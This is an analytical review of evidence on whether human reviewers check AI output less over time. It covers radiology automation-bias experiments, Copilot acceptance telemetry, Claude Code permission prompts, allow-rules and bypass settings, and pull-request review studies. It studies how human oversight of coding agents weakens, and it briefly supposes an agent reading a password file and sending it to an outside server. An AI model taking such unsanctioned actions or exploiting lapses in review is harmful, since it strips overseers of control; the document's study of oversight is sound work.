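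The experiment is also weaker evidence about trust than its design suggests, because every radiologist saw the 10 correct suggestions first. Without a comparison group that saw wrong suggestions from the start, we can't tell how much those 10 cases contributed to the result. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than real clinical systems make, and that no patient depended on the readings. The frequent errors may have made the radiologists more cautious. If so, radiologists would miss a larger share of the occasional errors made by a better system.

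In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, compared with 63.3% without the AI. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. This suggests that experience can protect people completely against some false alarms, but each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

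The effect was smaller still in another 2025 study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, in which participants diagnosed an X-ray themselves before seeing the AI's diagnosis. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. Committing to an answer first may have made people harder to mislead, but the images and participants also differed from those in the mammography experiment.

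An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cases where the AI missed the cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The readers seem to have treated the lack of a prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong. To measure this kind of failure, an organisation would need to withhold some correct flags as well as plant wrong ones.

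In a trial that Sánchez reviews, a 20-hour course on AI did not fully protect physicians from wrong suggestions. All 44 physicians had completed the course, but those who received language model advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

### What happens after a visible failure

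These experiments show that people follow bad advice, but they provide little evidence of how a reviewer's behavior changes from one task to the next. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people through six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, a coding agent wrote one correct solution, one with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

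Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had performed. So people can improve with exposure to an AI when they learn what they missed, which few reviewers do in ordinary work. But participants had also learned that the study contained hidden defects and had practised the format, so the feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

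Visible failures had a much shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct solution came in between. This is the pattern expected from complacency, where people start checking again after a failure and stop once the system works again. The evidence that one success is enough to undo the effect is limited, because the lower figure comes from only six people and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed the defect in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% at another. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty.

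Participants were poor judges of their own checking. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Repair time must explain part of that gap, but they also spent a larger share of the longer tasks not typing, which suggests they were reading or thinking.

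*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. A new display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. If an organisation asked its reviewers whether such a display had improved their work, they would probably say yes.

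Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people who often delegated work to AI agents fixed about as many silent defects as those who rarely did. If long exposure wears reviewers down, we would expect frequent users to fix fewer. But the study had 36 people reporting their own habits, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Programming skill mattered more, with beginners fixing 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixing 57.1%.

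### The same people over several days or weeks

Very few experiments follow the same reviewers for longer than one session. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions tests people only once, and so cannot show whether an effect lasts. It cites a few longer studies, mostly about trust. In one, logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time even though they knew it was imperfect.

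The best multi-session evidence from a planted failure is nearly twenty years old and does not involve AI suggestions. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures, and also tested whether they could detect a single failure of the automation over three sessions. Monitoring worsened as people gained experience with the system, and was worse when the system was more reliable. This supports a decline that continues beyond one session, but three sessions are much less exposure than a year on the job.

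Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, describe a more recent experiment from their own research. People who repeatedly received an AI's recommendations over-relied on them more often as time went on. The researchers had expected this in long, tiring sessions, but it also happened in short interactions spread over a longer period. Tiredness within a session can't easily explain that result, so it is the most relevant experimental evidence for a lasting decline. The paper doesn't give the size of the increase.

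Other studies ran for long enough but did not measure whether people caught the AI's mistakes. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tested whether people became better at spotting false news by themselves. Its 67 participants judged whether news items were real, first alone and then with a chatbot, in sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, came close to the right design on a much larger scale. They had 992 people discuss personal relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Participants rated the model as more competent with each session and became more willing to take its advice, although they found its responses no more appropriate than at the start. The researchers also planted impossible suggestions in a separate task about new uses for a household object, and counted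 how many people accepted. They did this only once, after the fifth session, so there is no first-day result to show whether participants' growing regard for the model made them worse at catching its errors.

The experiments show that people miss many planted errors, and there is fairly good evidence that people with other work to do miss more of them as a session goes on. It is still unknown whether the catch rate keeps falling over months of deployment. To test this, researchers could plant equally difficult errors in a reviewer's first week and again six months later, and also give the second set to new reviewers. If the experienced reviewers caught fewer errors than they had in their first week, and fewer than the new reviewers, long exposure to AI suggestions would be a likely cause.

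## Logs from coding tools: accepted completions and approved agent actions

Companies that make coding tools can track the same developers for months, which almost no experiment has done. Their automatic logs of what users did and when cover hundreds of thousands of developers. But the logs rarely show whether a suggestion was wrong, so researchers usually can't calculate a catch rate from them.

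The earliest of these logs cover inline completions. GitHub Copilot, launched in 2021, shows a suggested line or block of code in grey as the developer types, and the developer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it. More recent logs cover agents such as Claude Code.

### A rising acceptance rate

Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023), in *Sea Change in Software Development*, analysed telemetry from 934,533 Copilot users, who accepted about 30% of the suggestions they saw. Acceptance rose from 28.9% in the first three months of use to 32.1% in the next three and close to 34% in the sixth month, according to ITPro's news report on the study, *GitHub*. Dohmke worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot, and he and his co-authors interpret the rise as a growing benefit to developers as they learn to use the tool and trust it more.

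The same curve could mean that developers were checking less. The rise probably isn't due to sceptics giving up on Copilot, because it persisted when Dohmke and colleagues compared each developer only with their own earlier record. But that comparison can't separate changes in the developer from changes in the product, because developers gained experience over the same months that Copilot was changing. They attribute part of the increase to improvements in Copilot.

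Developers who had been least active on GitHub before using Copilot accepted 31.9% of suggestions, compared with 26.2% for the most active. Dohmke and colleagues conclude that less experienced developers benefit more. These developers might also accept more suggestions because they miss more errors, as the beginners did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, or because they write more of the routine code that Copilot handles well.

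Dohmke and colleagues saw no sign of the rise in acceptance slowing after six months, but later figures suggest that it does. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Dasdan, Bakal and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 400 developers who used the tool. Over 26 days in late 2024, they accepted 33% of suggestions and 20% of suggested lines. ZoomInfo had begun its rollout in September 2023, so many of them had probably used Copilot for about a year. If the share of suggestions they accepted had kept rising at the pace of GitHub's early users, a little over one percentage point a month, it would have passed 40%. The comparison is rough because these were different people using a later version.

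*Intuition to Evidence* (2025) describes a much steeper rise at another company, where acceptance of an AI assistant's code went from 4.7% to 38.0% in six months. It then stayed between 35% and 38% while the volume of generated code kept growing. When developers reject 95% of a tool's suggestions, most likely the tool doesn't work well yet or they don't know how to use it. Fading vigilance is a poor explanation for an eightfold rise that then stops, although users who joined later may have held the average down.

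### Who is coding, and on what

Many organisations treat a high acceptance rate as a sign of success, partly because of *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022). The paper matched 2,047 survey responses from Copilot users to four weeks of telemetry. Acceptance rate, 27% overall, was the best predictor of how productive developers felt, ahead of measures such as how much of the accepted code survived. The correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between developers. ZoomInfo nevertheless adopted the measure on GitHub's recommendation. If developers accepted more suggestions because they had stopped checking them, a dashboard using this measure would show the rollout as more successful.

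Ziegler and colleagues themselves advise against using acceptance rate as the sole criterion, because a tool could raise its rate by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the two parts in turn.

Acceptance also varied over the week. Copilot users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Ziegler and colleagues found that this rise came mostly from a different group of people working at weekends, perhaps on personal projects that are easier to write code for. The time itself hardly mattered, and developers who normally worked on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions on the rare weekends when they coded. This is evidence against the idea that people relax and check less at weekends. ZoomInfo's rate usually rose at weekends too, but Dasdan and colleagues did not know why.

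Acceptance rates also depend on the type of work. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) gave 21 programmers short tasks to do with Copilot. Their acceptance rate ranged from 23.9% when editing existing code to 55.4% when writing tests, though only one person wrote tests. The gap was smaller between manipulating a dataset, at 24.8%, and writing boilerplate code, at 41.9%. If 30% of a team's suggestions shifted from dataset manipulation to boilerplate, its acceptance rate would rise by about 5 percentage points, as much as the average Copilot user's rate rose in six months, without any developer becoming less careful.

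### Accepting first and checking later

Even if we knew exactly why acceptance rises, we would learn little about review, because accepting a completion only puts text in a file. The code has no effect until the developer runs or shares it, and the developer can do the real check at any time before then.

The programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' study watched recordings of their sessions straight afterwards and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. They often accepted a suggestion before thinking about it, either to see the code with syntax highlighting or to see what Copilot would suggest next. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified before accepting.

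In about half of these cases, the programmer went back to verify the code immediately after accepting it. When Mozannar and colleagues included this later checking, the average verification time for such suggestions rose from about 3 seconds to 15. Timing only the gap between the suggestion appearing and the keystroke would miss nearly four-fifths of the checking time. The researchers recommend counting the accepted suggestions that are still in the code after, say, ten minutes.

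Developers often edit completions after accepting them. In Ziegler and colleagues' telemetry, the average developer had left 64% of accepted completions unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. Many of the edits were small, and about three-quarters of completions were still mostly intact after ten minutes.

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed telemetry from 800 users of JetBrains coding software between October 2022 and October 2024. Half had used the company's AI assistant every month from April 2024, and half had never used it. The number of characters typed grew by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. Deletions grew by 102 a month among AI users and by 7.6 among non-users.

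The AI users' deletions suggest that they don't passively keep whatever the AI gives them. But the deletion count includes every backspace and undo, and doesn't distinguish the AI's code from the developer's own. People who type more also delete more, though this may not explain the whole difference, since AI users added about 17 deletions for every 100 extra characters and non-users added about 10. However, Sergeyuk and colleagues selected the AI users for their sustained use, and these users were already more active in the software. Sergeyuk and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from a study by Sahoo and colleagues, in which developers later deleted 18% of the AI code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%.

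None of these studies tracks how much of their accepted code developers keep as they gain experience, which would be more informative than the acceptance rate. If developers were checking less, they would leave more of the accepted code untouched. A better tool would have the same effect, so interpreting this measure would require a separate estimate of the tool's error rate.

### Agents that ask before they act

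The permission prompts in Claude Code resemble review much more closely, because the command runs as soon as the developer approves it. Under manual approval, which was the default until Anthropic began to replace it in August 2026, the agent asks before it runs commands or modifies files, but not before it reads or searches them. Anthropic found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, which gives them plenty of opportunity to get used to these prompts.

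In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. This may not be a real trend, because Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure or whether both cover the same kinds of users. Its models also improved in those months, and some users switched to auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check.

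The approval rate also excludes every action that the developer has told the agent to take without asking. Developers can do this with a standing allow-rule, which lets the agent run any command that fits a pattern. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created such a rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 1 percentage point a week. These rules are often broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through a program such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. Users can also bypass permission checks entirely, and 25% of interactive sessions start that way.

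Allow-rules can make the approval rate misleading. Suppose an agent wants to take 100 actions, of which 70 run Python scripts. The developer approves all the scripts and refuses 3 of the other 30 actions, for an approval rate of 97%. The developer then adds a rule that lets Python scripts run without a prompt. If the developer still refuses 3 of the remaining 30 actions, the approval rate drops to 90%. An observer might think the developer had become more careful, although 70 actions now run without review. To interpret an approval rate, readers also need to know what share of actions still produce a prompt.

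### Abandoning oversight or changing its form

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compares users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

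The rise in auto-approval could mean that people stop overseeing the agent as they get used to it, but Anthropic argues that they oversee it differently. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The interruptions are the best evidence for this view, since people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in this view, and it uses the finding to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

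The increase in interruptions is fairly small. The Decoder, a news site, summarised the same data as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic also counts interruptions per turn, and experienced users may give the agent longer tasks, so they may be interrupting less often for the amount of work the agent does. For example, if a new user's agent takes 10 actions per turn, interrupting 5% of turns means one interruption for every 200 actions. If an experienced user's agent takes 30, interrupting 9% of turns means one for every 333.

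It is unclear how much longer the turns really are. The median turn in Claude Code stayed at around 45 seconds for months, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on telemetry from Jellyfish customers, found that people were active for 30% or less of the time in 83% of the very longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. Part of that gap exists because a few minutes of activity make up a smaller share of a longer turn.

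Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with safety. When Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons listed, though some corrections may have stopped one.

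Whether interrupting can replace approving depends on the type of mistake. An agent that has misunderstood its task may go wrong over several minutes, which gives a developer who is watching time to redirect it, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone reacts. Asking beforehand matters most for irreversible actions like this, which Anthropic estimates are only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API.

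Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands, so permission prompts weren't a strong defence to begin with. Developers who turn the prompts off may therefore be giving up less protection than it seems. Overall, the evidence suggests that experienced users still steer the agent's work, perhaps more actively than beginners do, but human oversight of individual commands was already weak and has probably declined further.

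### Other places where the checking might have gone

Developers may also be checking the agent's plans instead of its commands. The same users who refuse 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of plans, and a plan lets them consider a whole task at once. But rejecting a plan may be a normal way to ask for changes. Anthropic doesn't break down the plan figure by experience, so it isn't known whether people examine plans more closely as they stop examining commands.

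Some developers who approve agent actions without close review may rely on reading the finished code instead. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. This can be a reasonable way to divide attention, but the finished code may contain no trace of some harmful actions, such as an agent reading a file of passwords and sending it to an outside server.

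Two other survey results are harder to reconcile with the idea that developers save their attention for the decisions that matter most. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also more often approved the remaining requests without close review. Autonomy also varied much more between developers than between kinds of work, so it seems to depend more on personal habit than on the task. However, Wu and colleagues relied on developers' own accounts at a single point in time and did not aim for a representative sample.

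Some of the checking may have become unnecessary because the agent improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, according to Claude's own classification of the sessions.

### What would settle the question

Anthropic compared new and experienced Claude Code users but did not report how the same individuals changed, a weakness that the Copilot study partly avoided. The experienced users are also the ones who stayed, and anyone who distrusted the agent or had a bad accident with it may have left.

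Users who reached 750 sessions were also unusually active. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in those five months, a user had to start about five a day, weekends included. People who let the agent run unattended can start more sessions because they don't have to approve each step.

Such selection could produce the whole rise in auto-approval. Suppose a quarter of new users auto-approve 65% of their sessions from the beginning and the rest auto-approve 5%, for an average of 20%. If the first group is about four times as likely to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 58% of the experienced users, and the average will be 40% even though no one's behavior has changed. Anthropic also points out that manual approval was the default during the period it studied, so some of the rise may come from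 people discovering a setting they would have preferred all along. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would rule out the selection effect, but not the effect of the default.

Splitting the interruptions by approval mode would also help. If all users interrupted 1% of turns when approving manually and 21% when auto-approving, a move from 20% to 40% auto-approval would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%, the increase Anthropic found. Finding those two rates would be strong evidence that people watch the agent when they stop approving its actions manually. But the same overall figures could arise if most interruptions came from people who were still approving manually, while nobody watched the auto-approved sessions. Telemetry on which window the developer has open, which Sergeyuk and colleagues used for another purpose, could help distinguish these cases.

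The most useful data would show whether people interrupt the turns that are going wrong. Suppose that 10% of turns are. A developer who interrupts 45% of those and 5% of the others has an overall interruption rate of 9%, and so does a developer who interrupts 9% of both. The first is overseeing the agent, but the second's interruptions, like a nominal reviewer's approvals, don't depend on whether anything is wrong. To tell the two developers apart, someone would have to review a sample of turns, including many that nobody interrupted, and judge which had gone wrong.

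## Logs of pull request review

A pull request leaves a fuller record than a permission prompt. GitHub, a site where software teams store code and review changes, keeps each reviewer's name, comments and verdict (an approval, a request for changes, or neither), and the time of the review. Researchers can therefore follow one reviewer for months and count written objections as well as approvals.

Four longitudinal studies published between June and October 2026 use logs of pull request review to examine how review changed as AI wrote more of the code. In three, reviewers approved more or wrote less. In the fourth, developers merged far fewer agent-written changes without review than they had a few months earlier. Most of these findings are compatible because the studies mostly measure different things.

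### Reviewers who approve more with experience

In Yu and colleagues' study, 400 reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025, and their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The researchers also divided each reviewer's record into ten equal parts and pooled the matching parts across reviewers. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Among individual reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% less approving, and 20% did not change.

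Half of the reviewers wrote 17 reviews or fewer, so a tenth of a record is often only one or two reviews. But the pattern doesn't depend on these short records, since *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) found almost the same rise among the 173 reviewers with at least 20 reviews.

Something might have changed for all reviewers at once, such as the release of a better agent. To test this, Yu and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the date and the number of agent pull requests the person had already reviewed. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with the date for 46%, so the date seems to have had no consistent effect. The test is fairly weak, because a person's experience and the date always increase together and 17 reviews are too few to separate their effects with much confidence.

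The agents' changes might also have become easier to review. Their median size stayed flat, but a change can become simpler without becoming shorter.

To check whether reviewers had relaxed towards all code, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories (a repository holds one project's code and its history). In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for people's changes had dropped to 29.1%, about 10 percentage points below the rate for agents' changes. This is good evidence against a general relaxation, but it relies on monthly averages, and too few reviewers had enough data in both periods to repeat the comparison for each person.

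The comparison also can't rule out that the agents' code improved, since the main agents all received updates during 2025 and the study didn't measure code quality. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by a similar 9 to 10 points for Copilot, Devin and Codex. The researchers take this as a sign that the reviewers changed, since one agent's improvement would not affect approval of the others. But this result comes from only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and all three agents could have improved.

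The main argument for habituation is that reviewers commented less over time. They wrote an average of 1.01 comments per review in the first tenth of their records and 0.79 in the last, a drop of 22%. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate stayed level wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely. But the drop in comments is weaker evidence of habituation than it first appears, because a reviewer who inspects better code just as closely will also find less to comment on and approve more of it.

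The approval rate could even rise with no change in which pull requests eventually pass. A reviewer who comments twice on a pull request and then approves it has approved in one review out of three, or one out of two if the agent needs only one round of comments. This may have happened in the study, where reviews with no verdict fell from about 61% to 52% between the first and last tenths, a bigger drop than in requests for changes.

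The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes waiting time, so the increase doesn't mean that reviewers spent longer reading. The researchers suspect that backlogs grew. If so, overload could explain the rise in approvals just as well as habituation does.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) provides a partial substitute for the missing quality measure. It compares 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people in popular Python projects, and finds that the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the people's, or less often. The share of agent pull requests that projects merged also stayed fairly stable from the first months of agent use to the last. So reviewers don't seem to have let through unusually bad code. But comparing agents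 with people can't show whether the agents were improving during the months when reviewers became more approving.

### More changes than reviewers could handle

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By the end of that period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests.

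The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests.

The number of pull requests with a written review rose, even though their share of the total fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written review rose from 39 to about 65, silent approvals rose from about 50 to 150, and the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

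The records of individual reviewers are consistent with this. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments per month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This looks more like overload than habituation. People who had grown used to AI code would probably comment less even at a constant workload, but these reviewers commented as often as before and approved much of the rest of the pull requests without comment. Still, workload and experience with AI code increased together at this company, so habituation may have contributed.

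Part of the drop in coverage also came from the company's own decision. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The missing human reviews on those changes reflect policy rather than lapsed attention, but they reduce oversight at least as much, and a monthly chart of human review coverage would not distinguish the two causes.

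It is unclear how well the automated reviewers filled the gap. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined open-source pull requests that had received comments but no verdict. Projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by bots and 68% of those reviewed only by people. In about 60% of the bot-reviewed pull requests that projects abandoned, fewer than a third of the comments raised a serious problem. However, the merge rate may be lower because developers don't bother to review changes they don't want. The comment analysis also left out merged pull requests, so it can't show whether poor comments made abandonment more likely.

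He et al. looked for signs that thinner review was letting more errors through. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-labelled change than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The developers seem to have been busier in general, and their repairs did not increase disproportionately.

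This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a moderate decline could easily go undetected. If 10% of changes contained a defect and each human review caught 30% of the defects in the changes it covered, the drop in coverage would raise the number of defects that get through only from 7.3 to 8.0 per 100 changes. The revert rate would barely change, since developers fix many defects without reverting anything and discover others much later. The total number of defects would matter more to the company's customers. With 3.1 times as many changes, about 25 defects would get through in the time that 7 did before.

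After the company set its target, AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. This is consistent with the decline in written review, because these figures compare two kinds of change within a month, whereas the decline is a trend across months. Reviewers can become less likely to comment on either kind of change while still giving AI-labelled changes slightly more attention.

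Other data suggest that AI code attracts extra discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In contrast, the study by He and colleagues found more comments but no more rounds.

### Fewer merges without any human review

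Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, report the opposite trend, with human review of agents' changes becoming more common. They sampled public GitHub repositories that contained pull requests from both agents and people, and retrieved the full histories of 2,860 of them. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had received no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, while the share for human-written changes stayed at about 14%.

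The median time to merge agent-written changes also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours by early 2026. Agarwal and colleagues describe people as initially willing to merge agents' work unchecked, but later treating it much like anyone else's. They point out that this is the opposite of the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported.

A minority of projects accounts for much of the early figure. In the median project, almost no merged changes went without human review in any month, whether agents or people had written them. But 34% of the repositories with agent-written changes merged all of them without review in May 2025, compared with 13% in February 2026. Some of those projects may have become more careful, or the earliest users of coding agents may have been unusually relaxed and more cautious projects may have joined later. The monthly rates cover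 whichever projects used agents that month, so they can't separate these explanations.

Review also varied with the type of work. Projects that merged some changes without review did so for 69% of agents' test code, 41% of their refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. Reviewers seem to be sensibly saving their effort for riskier changes. If bug fixes made up more of agents' work by 2026 and tests made up less, the overall share merged without review would have fallen even if projects kept the same standards.

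### Fewer comments on larger changes

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) mainly proposes a way to test whether developers understand their AI-written work, but it also measures review in 2,135 repositories from prominent AI projects. It compares the first three months of 2024, before coding agents came into wide use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

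By June 2026, reviewers were writing 1.44 comments per thousand lines on changes with detectable AI involvement, 36% of the early-2024 rate. On other changes they wrote 1.82, or 46% of that rate. The share of changes reviewed by someone other than the author declined much less. It stayed at about 80% throughout the period for changes with no detected AI, and was usually somewhat lower for AI-assisted changes, at 71% in June 2026.

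Comments per line fell partly because pull requests became much longer. The study's monthly totals are detailed enough to separate this effect from the change in how much reviewers commented.

| Merged changes that a person reviewed | Average lines per change | Comments per 1,000 lines | Comments per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 366 | 3.96 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, AI detected | 772 | 1.44 | 1.11 |
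| June 2026, no AI detected | 603 | 1.82 | 1.10 |

Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments per change, close to the 22% drop that Yu and colleagues found. The rest of the decline in comments per line comes from changes having more lines. If each line is as likely to contain a problem as before, the per-line figure is the right measure, and reviewers are covering the code far more thinly. But the line counts include automatically generated files and copies of outside libraries, which reviewers have good reason to skip, so the loss of attention per line of meaningful code is probably between the per-change and per-line figures.

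The changes with no detected AI make a poor comparison group. The researchers could identify AI involvement only where a tool had left a trace, such as a signature in the change's description. Some tools leave none, so much of the supposedly human code from 2026 may also come from AI. This could explain why comments declined so much in both groups, though reviewers with heavier workloads might also have commented less on all changes.

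### Whether anyone reviewed, and how closely

The four studies differ in when they looked, which changes they counted and what they treated as a sign of weaker review.

| Study | Period | Changes counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | January to July 2025 | Agents' changes that a person reviewed | The same reviewers approve more and comment less |
| He and colleagues | January 2024 to April 2026 | All changes at one company | Fewer changes get a human review, and fewer get a written one |
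| Agarwal and colleagues | Mid-2025 to February 2026 | Merged changes in public projects | Fewer agent-written changes go in without human review |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Early 2024, then October 2025 to June 2026 | Merged changes in prominent AI projects | Coverage mostly holds, but comments become sparser |

Much of the conflict comes from the difference between whether a review happened and how thorough it was. Yu and colleagues studied only changes that were reviewed, so unreviewed changes could not affect their results. Agarwal and colleagues' headline figure improves when even one person reviews a change, however briefly. Suppose a project used to merge half of its agents' changes unseen and now has a reviewer who glances at each one and approves it. Its coverage has risen to 100%, and its reviewer's approval rate is also climbing. Both studies would describe the project correctly.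 Bodkin and colleagues found a similar combination in the AI projects they examined, with fairly steady coverage and fewer comments.

The two results also do not directly conflict, because the reviewers' records end in July 2025, when the decline in unreviewed merges had barely begun. It is not known whether those 400 people kept approving more while their projects became stricter, or became stricter themselves.

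Coverage fell at the company but rose or held steady in the public projects. The company had a target for merged pull requests, which rewards speed, and it chose to hand much of its review to software. An open-source maintainer who receives code from a stranger's agent has no such target and may have more reason to be suspicious. These differences could plausibly produce opposite trends, but no study compares enough organisations to confirm this.

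### The same reviewers or different ones

Yu et al. compare each reviewer with their own earlier record, as do He et al. in one analysis. He et al. found that after developers started using AI tools, their approvals without comment rose faster than their reviews with comments. The other results describe whole projects or companies, where the people and the work change from month to month.

Bodkin and colleagues separately tracked 42 accounts that used automation to submit huge numbers of pull requests, each merging at least 300 in some quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024, but only 20% by June 2026. Most of that drop was due to merged changes from repositories that had joined the data or become active later. Among the repositories active in every period, the June figure was 44%, only slightly below where it started.

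Following the same people avoids this problem but selects for reviewers who are willing to keep working with agents. Yu and colleagues included only people who had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, so their study would miss anyone who tried a few, disliked them and refused to look at more. The reviewers in the study may have been more open than their colleagues to approving agents' code.

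### The developer who asked for the code

Another disagreement is over who counts as an independent reviewer. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then reads the result might be checking someone else's work or proofreading their own. Agarwal and colleagues show that one of their results reverses depending on which of these views is taken.

In the average project, 40.1% of merged agent-written changes had comments or reviews only from the developer who had requested the change. One other person reviewed 4.6%, several people took part in 20.8%, and the remaining 34.5% had no human review. This last figure is higher than the 12% from February 2026 because it is an average over the whole period and gives every project equal weight. Someone other than the author took part in 48.0% of human-written changes.

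If the agent is counted as the author, the developer who asked for the change is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' changes had independent review, compared with 48.0% of people's. The agents' figure drops to 25.4% if the agent is counted as a tool and that developer as the author.

Whether the developer's check counts as review depends on the purpose of the review. If the purpose is to catch the agent's mistakes, it counts, because the developer can reject the code. But the developer also wrote the request, so they are badly placed to notice that it was misguided or ambiguous. If a team used to have one person write the code and another read it, and now has one person prompt an agent and approve what it produces, one fewer person looks at the code.

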